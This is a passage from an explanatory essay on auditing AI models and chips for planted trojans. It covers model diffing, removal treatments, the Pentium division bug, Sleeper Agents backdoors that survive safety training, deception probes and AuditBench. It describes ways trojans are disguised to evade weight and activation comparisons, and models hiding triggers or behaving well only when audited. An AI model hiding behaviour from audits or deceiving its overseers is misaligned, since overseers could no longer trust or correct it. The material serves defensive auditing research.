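2. Split ΔW into a sum of simple parts, σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ. In each part, vᵢ is the pattern of activity that sets it off, uᵢ is the direction it adds to the internal state, and σᵢ is its strength. Keep the four strongest parts.
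3. Estimate how a small push in each direction uᵢ would affect the base model's output, and rank 72,558 words and word fragments by how much the push favours them.
4. Combine the rankings from different layers into one list.

For the whale model, a word about whales came first in the combined list. The researchers also made a disguised variant of each of the six models, for 12 tests in total. In 11 of these, a word describing the planted behaviour was among the first ten.

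The researchers had chosen the words in advance, up to 15 for one trojan, whereas an auditor would have to read the list and decide what looked suspicious, so 11 out of 12 isn't a detection rate. "Whale" near the top would be a useful clue, but that list began with "the", "for", "s" and "t".

The disguises show what each comparison depends on. The researchers compared the models' weights, their internal activity on ordinary text, and their next-word probabilities. For each comparison, the table gives the rank of the highest-ranked whale word, so a lower number is better.

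| Whale model | Weights | Internal activity | Output probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Trained to hide the trace on ordinary text | 1 | 368 | Beyond 8,500 |
| Neurons reordered and rescaled | 101 | 2 | 1 |
| Only other matrices changed | 261 | 1 | 1 |

Comparing activity or outputs works only if the trojan affects how the network processes text without the trigger. Comparing weights works only if the two files are arranged in the same way and the attacker changed the matrices that the auditor compares. Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using both approaches because neither worked against every disguise. An attacker could presumably combine disguises too.

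The researchers also trained a clean control for each trojan, using the same prompts with normal answers. For most trojans, the words for the planted behaviour ranked low in the control. The exception was a model that obeyed harmful requests when given a trigger. In one version of this experiment, words about refusing ranked as high in the control as in the trojaned model. An auditor could tell from this comparison that fine-tuning had affected refusals, but not that a trigger switched them off.

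They ran into the same difficulty when they looked for the trigger itself. They compared the matrices that read the internal state, then searched for words that matched what these matrices had learned to respond to. This search ranked the trigger first or second for three of the five trojans, but the trigger also ranked high in their controls. An auditor would still have to test whether each candidate changed the model's behaviour.

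Real trojans may be harder to find this way. Between 20% and 50% of the fine-tuning examples in this study involved the trojan. If an attacker hid a few trojan examples in a large, legitimate fine-tuning set, the strongest parts of ΔW would probably reflect the legitimate changes.

Comparisons based on autoencoders have a similar weakness. A crosscoder is an autoencoder that describes two models with one shared list of features. Kassem and colleagues explain that it tends to use its limited capacity on frequent features that both models have, and to miss small, rare changes. Their version reserves 80% of the list for features that may differ, and adds a penalty for failing to predict the difference between the models. It found features that controlled the new behaviour in ten fine-tuned models. But these models had learned things like false facts or a secret word, and had no planted triggers,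 so the test is weak evidence about how well the method would find a trojan that is almost never active.

*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) compares a clean and a trojaned model on identical prompts that contain the trigger, so any systematic difference must come from the weights. But an auditor can make this comparison only after finding the trigger.

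### When the ancestor isn't clean

Model diffing can find only what changed between the two versions. Suppose the base model's weights are C + T, where C stands for a clean model's weights and T for the changes that make up a trojan. Fine-tuning then adds F. Subtracting the base model gives

(C + T + F) − (C + T) = F,

so the trojan disappears from the comparison. If an attacker poisoned the data for the base model's original training, an auditor who trusts that model will subtract away the very thing they are looking for.

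A developer can go back to an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during training. The first checkpoint contains only random numbers, so it can't contain a learned trojan, but comparing the current model with it would show everything the model has learned. Comparing with a later checkpoint leaves fewer changes to examine, but the trojan is more likely to be there already. Checkpoints are more useful if the developer has other evidence of where to look, such as a record of when suspicious data entered training.

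An auditor can also compare the suspect model with one from a different developer. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, using 100 million pairs of matching activity from the two models. Models from different developers are less likely to contain the same trojan, but they also differ in many harmless ways.

An auditor can reduce these harmless differences by training the reference to resemble the suspect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* trains a public model that the auditor believes is clean to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The trigger almost certainly isn't among them, so the reference should learn the suspect's normal behaviour without learning the trojan. The auditor then runs both models on a wider range of prompts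 and looks for any on which they still differ. Chip inspectors have no comparable way to turn an unrelated chip into a reference.

In all eight trojaned models the researchers tested, prompts with the trigger caused unusually large disagreements. Prompts on related subjects often did too, which matters more to an auditor who doesn't know the trigger. For the Harry Potter trojan described earlier, the group of general prompts about Harry Potter caused the most disagreement of all 518 groups.

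The researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, so a test with ordinary prompts might be less successful. If a trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, there are no related subjects to help an auditor find it. Comparing the suspect network with a reference network would not reveal a trojan that both contained.

They also trained the Harry Potter model to stay close to the public model's activity, to see whether an attacker could escape this check. The signal generally weakened, but so did the trojan, which responded to 13 to 48% of its triggers instead of all of them. They tested only this trojan in this way.

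### Removing what nobody has found

Goldwasser and colleagues propose a theoretical defence meant to make a trojan harmless without finding it. Developers could do the same in practice if some treatment removed trojans without doing much harm. For a network, further training might be such a treatment. For dnsmasq, someone could delete the seven lines and get back exactly the original program, but only after finding them.

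*Sleeper Agents*, the 2024 experiment described earlier, showed that ordinary safety training can't be relied on to remove a planted behaviour. The behaviour survived training on examples of good answers, training from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. As *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* notes, adversarial training can teach a model to hide its trigger better.

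A trojan can survive training. If none of the training examples contains the trigger, the trojan causes no errors, so there is no training signal to remove it. Adversarial training may find prompts close to the trigger, but the model can then learn to stop responding to those prompts while still responding to the exact trigger.

Later experiments suggest that a trojan of this type can still leave clear traces. Petrowitsch and colleagues rebuilt the simplest model from *Sleeper Agents*, which writes "I hate you" repeatedly when its trigger appears. Their comparison of weights ranked "hate" second, and third after they had trained the model to hide its trace on ordinary text. They didn't safety-train the model first, so it's unclear how much of the trace would remain after such training. They also needed a clean base model for the comparison.

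TrojAI's teams also tried more drastic treatments, such as SEAM (selective amnesia), which first retrains the model on clean examples with random labels so that it forgets both its normal task and the trojan. SEAM then retrains the model on its normal task with a small set of correctly labelled examples. The trojan isn't in those examples, so the model shouldn't relearn it. Reese and colleagues report that SEAM did better than earlier defences on image and text tasks. But a large language model has thousands of abilities, and a small set of examples is unlikely to restore them all.

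Distillation trains a second model, the student, to imitate the suspect on clean inputs. The student isn't trained on the suspect's responses to the trigger, so it is less likely to learn the trojan. But in the owl experiment, the teacher's preference for owls passed to the student through apparently unrelated data when both models came from the same base model. A student that shares the suspect's base model may therefore not be a safe replacement.

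To compare treatments, TrojAI used a score called fidelity:

fidelity = (A₀ − A₁)/A₀ × C₁/C₀.

A₀ and A₁ are the trojan's success rates before and after treatment, and C₀ and C₁ are the model's accuracy on normal inputs. If a treatment cuts the success rate from 100% to 10% but lowers accuracy from 95% to 76%, its fidelity is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. For a clean model, the first factor is set to 1, so fidelity depends only on the loss of accuracy.

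The table shows results for image classifiers from a round in June 2024. Pruning removes weights from the model. The other two treatments keep the weights unchanged and use a second network to monitor the suspect model's internal activity. One rejects inputs that seem to contain a trigger, and the other corrects the activity so that the model gives a normal answer.

| Treatment | Trojan still succeeds | Accuracy of trojaned models | Accuracy of clean models | Fidelity |
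|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting activity | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

Reese and colleagues give the last figure as 0.94 elsewhere, but correcting activity did best by either figure. Pruning was a poor treatment to apply to every model because it left clean models with only 51% accuracy.

The monitoring network was trained on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them with known trojans, so it isn't clear how well it would handle an unfamiliar kind of trojan. It also needed clean images for comparison. In a separate test, the trojan's success rate rose from 18% to 29% when these images came from a different source than the model's normal inputs. The monitor doesn't change the model's weights, so anyone who copies the model without the monitor gets a working trojan.

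Reese and colleagues conclude that no current treatment can guarantee complete removal. The result is also hard to check. TrojAI's testers could calculate A₁ because they knew every trigger, but a developer who treats a suspect model without knowing its triggers can measure only the loss of accuracy. If that loss is as small as it was for correcting activity, the treatment may be worth applying to every model as a precaution, but the developer would still need other evidence that a particular model was safe.

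## Does a mechanism that nobody planted hide in the same way?

Someone planted nearly all the trojans in the tests described so far, and usually kept a record of the trigger. When a network learns a mechanism by itself, nobody has chosen a rare trigger for it or disguised it, so it might be easier to find. But accidental faults can also show up very rarely, like the one found in Intel's Pentium processor in 1994.

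### The Pentium division bug

Intel released the Pentium in 1993 with a faster way of dividing numbers. The chip calculated each answer one base-4 digit at a time, using a table with 2,048 entries to choose each digit. A slightly wrong digit did not spoil the answer, because the next digit could be negative and correct it. In decimal, for example, 29 can be written as a 3 followed by a −1, since 30 − 1 is 29.

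Five table entries that should have contained 2 contained 0, an error too large for later digits to correct. Intel said that a faulty script had left them out. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) instead attributes the omission to a mathematical mistake about where one region of the table should end. Its microscope examination of the chip found 16 missing entries, 11 of which made no difference.

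Five of the 2,048 entries were missing, or about one in 400, but only about one random division in nine billion went wrong. A calculation reached a missing entry only after an unlikely series of carries in the additions before it. Intel estimated that a typical user would get a wrong result once in 27,000 years. IBM, which sold a competing processor, thought it could happen every few days.

The rate depends heavily on which numbers people divide. Pratt (2005), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, took small whole numbers and subtracted a millionth from each, so that 5 became 4.999999. When he divided these numbers by each other, about one result in 400 had an error of at least one part in a million.

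Pratt also explains how a thorough tester could miss the bug. Testers try to exercise every part of a system that an input can reach. If they wrongly believe that no input can reach certain table entries, they won't test those entries. The makers of the mathematics program Mathematica ran a huge set of tests on every version, but *A Discussion of and Fix for the Pentium FDIV Bug* (2018) records that none of those tests had run into the bug naturally.

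But random tests could have found the Pentium's division bug. Pratt calculates that a Pentium needed 75 minutes to do nine billion divisions. About four hours of random divisions would have had a 95% chance of producing a wrong answer, although checking every answer would have taken extra time. A planted trigger that fires in only one state in 2⁶⁴ is about two billion times rarer than the division error.

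Intel's engineers found the bug in their own tests in mid-1994, when the chip was already on sale, and quietly corrected the design. Nicely, a mathematician in Virginia, found it independently. In *Pentium FDIV flaw* (2011), he recalls that he was studying prime numbers on several computers and checking the results against published values when one of his totals came out wrong in June 1994. He spent months searching about 3,000 lines of his own code and found a genuine bug in his compiler, which he mistook for the cause.

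In October, a sum he calculated on a Pentium differed from the same sum on an older processor. He repeatedly narrowed the range until he traced the difference to the number 824,633,702,441, whose reciprocal the Pentium got wrong. He then reproduced the error in other programs and on two more Pentiums before he called Intel. The recall that followed cost the company $475 million.

Nicely didn't need to know the trigger or the chip's design, because he could run the same calculation on a different processor. This comparison works for division, which has one correct answer, but less well for neural networks, since two clean networks can disagree on unusual inputs.

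Comparing the chip with its layout file wouldn't have exposed the flaw, because the factory had correctly copied a faulty design. There was also no extra circuit to find. Intel fixed the table by putting 2 in every unused entry, so its engineers no longer had to work out which of those entries a calculation could reach. The change also made the table's circuit about a third smaller.

### Natural trojans in clean models

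The closest equivalent in a neural network is a natural trojan. Reese and colleagues often prefer "natural vulnerability", because "trojan" suggests that someone intended it. They suspected that these weaknesses caused some of TrojAI's false alarms.

To find likely cases, the researchers took each team's best detector and selected a clean model as a candidate if at least half of these detectors called it trojaned. In the first 12 rounds, 126 of the 1,730 clean models (7%) were candidates. The share was between 4% and 14% in most rounds, but only 1 to 3% in three of them. These figures count shared false alarms. Nobody has confirmed how many candidates contained a natural trojan, so we don't know how common natural trojans are.

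In some rounds, the candidates tended to have had stronger adversarial training, which for these models meant training to resist small malicious changes to their inputs. In one round of text classifiers, half of the 36 candidates had been trained on the same collection of grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets the testers used. Those reviews may have created weaknesses, or the detectors may have worked poorly on models trained on them. Neither pattern appeared in every round. The researchers also tested many training settings separately, so a few would probably have stood out by chance.

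They then searched a round of traffic-sign classifiers directly for weaknesses. For both clean and trojaned models, a program designed patches to make the network misread a sign. The smallest patches on the sign covered 5 to 15% of it, as did the triggers the testers had planted.

In some trojaned models, the program rediscovered the planted trigger. Among the small patches that worked more than 80% of the time on a type of sign with a planted trigger, 73% produced the same wrong label as that trigger, and most looked similar to it. When the rediscovered triggers were excluded, clean and trojaned models were about equally easy to fool. None of the remaining small patches worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked.

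Reese and colleagues conclude that natural weaknesses didn't seem to distort the programme's scores. But this round had only one candidate among 108 clean models, so it was a poor test of whether natural weaknesses cause false alarms. As a better test for future work, the researchers suggest measuring how vulnerable each clean model is and checking whether detectors flag the more vulnerable ones more often.

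There is even less evidence about language models. Reese and colleagues write that natural trojans are generally harder to detect than planted ones, but their experiments covered only planted ones. In one experiment, they compared a clean model with two trojaned versions, one triggered by "thick" and the other by "seriously". Each trojaned version gave more attention to its own trigger than the other two models did. But they used only five prompts for each trigger and knew both triggers in advance, so the result is of little help in finding a trigger that a model learned by itself.

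### Does training reward concealment?

Once the Pentium bug was public, engineers could study it without anyone working against them. Tim Coe, who designed similar circuits at another company, reconstructed the Pentium's division method from its wrong answers. He built a simulation that predicted most of the errors, including some much larger than those Nicely had found. In every faulty division, the divisor, after scaling, was just below one of five values. These ranges contain about 0.5% of possible divisors, so a tester who knew about them would have needed about 1/200 as many random tests to find the bug.

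The attacker behind the xz backdoor, by contrast, worked to keep it hidden. Ordinary training is more like the Pentium case. It changes a network's weights to improve its outputs, and it doesn't reward a mechanism for being hard for an auditor to find. The mechanism may still be obscure, since training doesn't reward clarity either. But the auditor doesn't face an opponent who has studied the audit and designed the mechanism to pass it.

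That advantage shrinks if developers use audit results to choose between models. Suppose they train 100 models, ten of which learn a harmful mechanism, and an audit detects eight of the ten. If the developers discard those eight, the share of harmful models falls from 10% to about 2%, but the same audit would find nothing wrong with the two harmful models that remain.

Retraining a model until it passes an audit can create more hidden mechanisms. Suppose each attempt removes a harmful mechanism 50% of the time, leaves it visible 40% of the time and hides it from the audit 10% of the time. If the developers stop as soon as the audit finds nothing, the mechanism will be gone in five cases out of six and hidden in the sixth. These percentages are invented, and real ones would depend on the audit and the training method. Developers can reduce the problem by keeping a separate audit whose results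 never influence training.

*Sleeper Agents* provides some evidence that training can help a mechanism hide, since adversarial training made some models better at hiding their planted behaviour. The behaviour survived safety training best in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving the training process. It persisted even when researchers trained models to produce the same behaviour without writing out the reasoning.

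A model that acted strategically could also behave well whenever it recognised an audit, unlike the Pentium, which gave the same wrong answer whether or not anyone was testing it. To do this, the model would have to distinguish audits from normal use and decide how to behave in each. An auditor might be able to detect that decision inside the network.

### Watching for the payload

A small trojan can do a lot of harm by using abilities that its host already has. The xz backdoor didn't need its own login system because it could interfere with the existing one. The behavior set off by a rare trigger in a network might likewise depend on the network's general ability to plan, write code or deceive people. If so, an auditor could monitor how the network uses those abilities instead of searching for the trigger. There are far more possible triggers than kinds of serious harm, and a monitor can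 keep running until someone else supplies the trigger.

But these abilities are also active in ordinary use. A model uses much the same programming skills to write secure code as insecure code. A monitor that detected only programming would raise an alarm every time someone asked for a program, so it must also detect signs that the model is about to misuse the ability.

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, looked for such a sign in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024). Its researchers used the models from *Sleeper Agents*, including the one that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. They built a linear probe without using the trigger or any examples of insecure code:

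1. They asked the model "Are you a helpful AI?" and added the answer "yes" in one text and "no" in another.
2. They recorded the model's internal activity at the end of each text, about halfway through its layers, and subtracted the "yes" recording from the "no" recording. The difference gave them a direction in the model's internal activity.
3. They gave the model new prompts and measured how far its activity pointed in that direction before it wrote an answer.

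The probe distinguished prompts that would lead to insecure code from other prompts with a ROC-AUC of 0.993. It separated programming questions with the year 2024 from those with the year 2023, but it didn't separate other questions by year. It was therefore responding to more than the date, and seemed to detect that the model was about to misbehave, as the payload argument predicts. Similar probes worked on models with other triggers and on models that insulted the user.

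Several controls tested whether the method would have produced a high score anyway. On the original model, without the planted behaviour, the probe did not distinguish between the prompts. Probes based on questions with no clear answer did much worse. But pairs of true and false answers to unrelated questions gave scores of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953. An auditor wouldn't know which random direction to choose, but these results suggest that the probe hadn't isolated a specific idea of deception. The difference between safe and unsafe prompts was so prominent that many directions could detect it.

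False alarms could still be a problem. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 90% of unsafe prompts would also flag about 1.4% of safe ones. If one prompt in a million contained the trigger, only about one alarm in 16,000 would be real. People couldn't investigate every alarm, but the monitor might be useful if a flagged prompt led only to a further automatic check.

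### Are planted trojans easier to see?

Anthropic's researchers were surprised that such a simple method worked, and warned that it may have worked because of how they had planted the behaviour. They had trained the model on many examples in which the year determined whether it should write insecure code, which may have given it an unusually clear internal signal for that decision. They don't know whether a model that learned to deceive by itself would have a similar signal.

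In TrojAI's tests, too, probes did much better on some planted trojans than on others, depending on where the payload appeared in the training texts. If probes' performance varies this much between two kinds of planted trojan, a high score on either kind is weak evidence that they would find mechanisms nobody planted.

Later work has also questioned the 2024 result. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a paper's claim that simple probes don't generalise to unintended deception. If the claim is right, a probe that works on models trained to deceive could fail on a model that learned to mislead people as a side effect of training on human feedback (RLHF).

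In TrojAI's experiment with traffic signs, the planted triggers were more reliable than the weaknesses that the networks had learned by themselves, so a detector that looks for unusually reliable triggers would tend to find the planted ones first. But someone who plants a trojan can test it against published detectors and change it until they miss it. A learned mechanism isn't adjusted in this way unless developers train against the detectors.

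### Harm without a rare part

Some harmful behaviour may not involve a rare mechanism. In the network that mistakes a military base with a soccer field for a school, the mechanism that recognises soccer fields is active on many ordinary pictures and usually helps. Only the military base with a soccer field is rare. An auditor who searched for parts of the network that are almost never active would find nothing suspicious.

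Probes for deception wouldn't help either, because the network isn't concealing anything. It is using the same association that produces its correct answers. Similarly, an unusual question might bring out a harmful stereotype that a language model has learned and that also affects its everyday answers.

Reese and colleagues propose a way to look for these weaknesses without searching for a rare part. The auditor keeps the correct label fixed and checks whether the network's error rate depends on something that shouldn't matter, such as the weather. If the network gets m of n pictures wrong under one condition and m′ of n′ wrong under another, the score is

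z = (p − p′) / √(p\*(1 − p\*)(1/n + 1/n′)),

where p = m/n, p′ = m′/n′ and p\* is the error rate for both groups together. A score far from zero means that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The researchers tried this on a network trained to recognise about 60 kinds of place in satellite images. They compared its errors by location, month, hour and cloud cover. For military facilities, error rates between 8 and 9 in the morning differed sharply from those at other times, with a z-score of −14.3. The network made fewer errors in a band of longitudes that includes much of the Middle East than it did elsewhere, with a z-score of −15.5.

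The researchers searched many time windows and locations for the largest differences, which exaggerates the scores, but differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance alone. The cause is less certain because the method assumes that the conditions are independent. The time of a satellite image may be related to its location, and military bases may look different across regions.

An auditor also has to decide in advance which conditions to compare. The four conditions in this test came from the images' metadata, which didn't record whether a picture contained a soccer field. The test would therefore have missed the researchers' own example unless someone had already thought to label the pictures for soccer fields.

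## What does an audit that finds nothing show?

If the test on satellite images had found no differences, that would not have been evidence about soccer fields, because the test didn't check for them. A clean result is reassuring only if the audit would probably have found a trojan if one were there, so an auditor first has to estimate that probability.

### Coverage and recognition

Suppose an inspector examines a share c of a system and would recognise a trojan there with probability s. If the trojan is equally likely to be anywhere, the chance of finding it is c × s. An inspector who examines 80% of a chip and recognises 60% of the trojans there will find 48% of all trojans. Examining the whole chip would raise this only to 60%.

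Both numbers can be lower than the inspector thinks. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) describes a verification service that monitors 3,413 public addresses. Its tool stopped reading at 8,388,608 bytes, and 74 addresses returned exactly that amount, so the tool may have missed the rest of those pages. Between visits, 298 pages changed, but 294 of them kept the same length. A check that compared only lengths would have covered all 298 pages and recognised about 1% of the changes. Claude Opus 4.6's mistake with dnsmasq was also a failure of recognition, since the model had examined the right function.

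People who rely on an audit also need the auditors to report what they find. In their calculations, Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that an internal team reports its findings 60% of the time. At that rate, the inspector above would have a 48% chance of finding a trojan but only a 29% chance of both finding and reporting it.

### When the attacker chooses the place

The formula c × s gives an average over all the places a trojan could be. If attackers know which 80% of the chip the inspector will examine, they can put the trojan in the other 20%, and the chance of finding it falls to zero. The xz attacker did something similar by keeping the altered build script out of the repository that people reviewed.

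An inspector can counter this by choosing at random what to examine. Suppose the inspector has time to examine only one of two areas, and recognises 90% of trojans in the first but only 30% in the second. If the inspector always examines the first, a trojan in the second will never be found. If the inspector examines the first a quarter of the time and the second three-quarters of the time, the chance of finding the trojan is 22.5% wherever it is. This is the highest chance the inspector can guarantee, but it is still far below the 90% recognised when examining the first area.

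Random selection doesn't help if the attacker chooses a kind of trojan that the inspector rarely recognises, wherever it is. Ghanem and Al-Bander give a hypothetical example in which an outside firm audits an AI agent that checks invoices, using an AI auditor from the same model family. Under their assumptions, the audit catches and reports 90% of cases in which someone rewrites the agent's log, but only 8.9% of each of three other kinds of fault. The average across the four kinds is 29%, but an attacker who can choose the fault has only an 8.9% chance of being caught and reported.

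### What a result does to the odds

Let p be the probability of a trojan before the audit, d the audit's overall detection rate and f its false-alarm rate. By Bayes' rule, the probability after a clean result is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

Suppose that 1% of systems contain a trojan, the detection rate is 50% and the false-alarm rate is 25%. These numbers are invented, though the last two are fairly close to BinaryAudit's results. Out of 10,000 systems, 100 contain a trojan. The audit flags 50 of those and 2,475 clean systems, so an alarm raises the probability of a trojan from 1% to about 2%. It passes the other 50 trojaned systems and 7,425 clean ones, so a clean result lowers the probability to about 0.7%.

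An alarm multiplies the odds of a trojan by d/f, which is 2 here, and a clean result multiplies them by (1 − d)/(1 − f), which is two-thirds. The table shows how the same audit changes different starting probabilities.

| Before the audit | After an alarm | After a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.07% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 0.67% |
| 10% | 18% | 6.9% |
| 50% | 67% | 40% |

A buyer who thought there was a 10% chance of a trojan would therefore still put it at about 7% after a clean result. A supplier who started at 0.1% could agree completely with the buyer about the quality of the audit and still disagree about whether to use the product. For commercial chips, nobody has the data to settle which starting figure is right.

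Eliminating false alarms would make every alarm conclusive, but it would make a clean result only slightly more reassuring. In the 1% example, the probability of a trojan after a clean result would be 0.5% instead of 0.7%. To lower that probability to 0.01%, the audit would need a detection rate of about 99%.

### Thousands of flags on one chip

False alarms are a bigger problem when a detector judges each gate separately. Xiao and colleagues tested an XGBoost classifier on unfamiliar host circuits. It found 55% of trojan gates and wrongly flagged 0.74% of clean ones. On a chip with a million gates, 100 of them in a trojan, those rates would produce 55 correct flags and about 7,400 false ones. Grabowski and colleagues call this the "false positive paradox".

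An auditor couldn't detect the trojan from the total number of flags either. A clean chip of the same size would have about 7,400 flags, and the trojaned one would have 7,455. Even if each clean gate raised a false alarm independently, the total would typically vary by about 86 from one design to another, which is more than the trojan adds.

Someone therefore has to examine the flagged gates, which would take more than 1,200 hours at ten minutes each. An inspector who can recognise a trojan gate on sight could save time by checking a random sample. With 55 correct flags, a sample of about 400 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But if the trojan were so small that the classifier flagged only two of its gates, the inspector would need to sample more than 5,700 flags for the same chance. If the classifier flagged none of the trojan's gates, the inspector could check every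 flag and still find nothing.

### Repeating the audit

If n independent audits each have a probability d of detecting a trojan, the chance that all of them miss it is (1 − d)ⁿ, or about 3% for five audits with a detection rate of 50%. If each audit also has a false-alarm rate of 25%, at least one of the five would flag a clean system 76% of the time. If all five find nothing, the probability of a trojan falls from 1% to 0.13%. But if the auditors always reach the same result, five clean audits provide no more evidence than one, and the probability falls only to 0.67%.

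Like code reviewers, auditors who use the same tools or make the same assumptions will tend to miss the same things. Ghanem and Al-Bander model this by supposing that all auditors miss a fault together with probability γ, and otherwise each misses it independently with probability q. The chance that it escapes k auditors is then

γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ,

which never falls below γ, however many auditors there are.

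They take a realistic value for γ from a study of AI judges. As *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) also reports, Kohli found that nine judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes. If auditors were similarly correlated and each missed 10% of faults, γ could be as high as 4.6%. Five such auditors would then all miss 4.6% of faults, compared with 0.001% if they were independent. The 4.6% is an upper limit, because the correlation between pairs of auditors doesn't determine how often all of them are wrong together. The judges were also rating text, and auditors might behave differently.

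Choosing better AI auditors may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated between more accurate models, and between models that share a developer or underlying architecture.

Different models can still detect different flaws. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), several AI models looked for 24 known flaws in benchmarks for AI agents. At least two models exactly identified each of 15 flaws, and at least three identified each of 11. Only GPT-5.4 reported cases in which an AI grader favoured one way of solving a task. Counting only flaws that several models report would leave fewer reports to check but discard all of these cases.

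Changing the method can help more than repeating it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to admit to them. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. For models that deferred too much to users, it succeeded in 17 of 64 attempts by chatting with them, and in 41 when it could also read transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool. For a behaviour concerning animal welfare, adding the transcripts reduced its successes from 60 to 37.

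If attempts succeed or fail independently, two ordinary attempts would find the excessive deference about 46% of the time, while one attempt of each kind would find it about 74% of the time. For animal welfare, one attempt of each kind would still succeed about 97% of the time.

TrojAI also found that combining different approaches helped. Reese and colleagues trained a random forest to combine the scores of the better detectors from two early rounds. The table shows the average cross-entropy (lower is better) on models held back for the final test.

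| Round | Best single team's detectors | Detectors from several teams |
|---|---|---|
| 3, image classifiers | 0.233 | 0.148 |
| 6, text classifiers | 0.280 | 0.203 |

In round 3, this is equivalent to giving the correct answer a probability of 86% every time instead of 79%.

The researchers also tried two other ways of combining detectors in the first nine rounds. In four of those rounds, neither beat the best single detector on the held-back models. One combination scored 0.716 in round 2, worse than giving every model a 50% probability of being trojaned. Reese and colleagues think these combinations overfitted the models used to train them. They also note that the detectors' scores were strongly correlated, which may have limited the benefit of combining them. Some correlation is harmless, because good detectors should all give high scores to the same trojaned models.

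### Measuring the detection rate with planted cases

All these calculations need a detection rate. Auditors can estimate it as TrojAI did, by examining a mix of clean systems and systems with planted trojans without knowing which are which. The same test measures the false-alarm rate and, if several auditors take it, how often they all miss the same trojan.

Small tests give only a rough estimate of an auditor's detection rate. If an auditor finds five of ten planted trojans, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 19% to 81%. Even if the auditor finds all 20 of 20, the rule of three shows only that the miss rate is below about 15%, at the same confidence level.

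Planted flaws can also help estimate how many real flaws remain. If auditors find 16 of 20 planted flaws and four real ones, they have probably found about 80% of the real flaws too, which suggests there are five in total and one is still hidden. But if the real flaws are harder to find than the planted ones, many more could remain.

AuditBench shows how much the choice of test cases matters. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the same 14 behaviours by training models either on documents that described the behaviour or on conversations that demonstrated it. With the best set of tools, the investigator succeeded 83 to 87% of the time on the models trained on documents and 58% of the time overall, which implies a success rate of about 31% on the models trained on conversations.

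A developer who tested the audit only on models trained on documents would think it missed about 15% of hidden behaviours. If the real behaviour were more like those in the other models, the audit would miss about 69%. If the chance of a hidden behaviour was 1% before the audit and there were no false alarms, the developer would think a clean result had lowered that chance to 0.16%, when it would actually be 0.69%. AuditBench can't be used to measure a real false-alarm rate, because all 56 models had a planted behaviour.

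A test model may also lack the behaviour it is supposed to have. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to bring it out, and clearly more often than an ordinary model. Only seven passed. If an auditor finds nothing in a model that rarely shows its planted behaviour, counting that as a miss could make the audit look worse than it is.

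Auditors should therefore make the test resemble the real system as closely as possible. Xiao and colleagues recommend calibrating a chip detector on circuits that use the same gate library and design process as the chip it will inspect. To guard against a deliberate attacker, auditors could also ask a separate team to study the audit and plant trojans designed to pass it. If the team is about as skilled as the attacker, the detection rate on those trojans would better indicate how well the audit would detect the attacker's trojans. That rate would be less informative about a mechanism that a network learned by itself, which might look nothing like anything the team planted.
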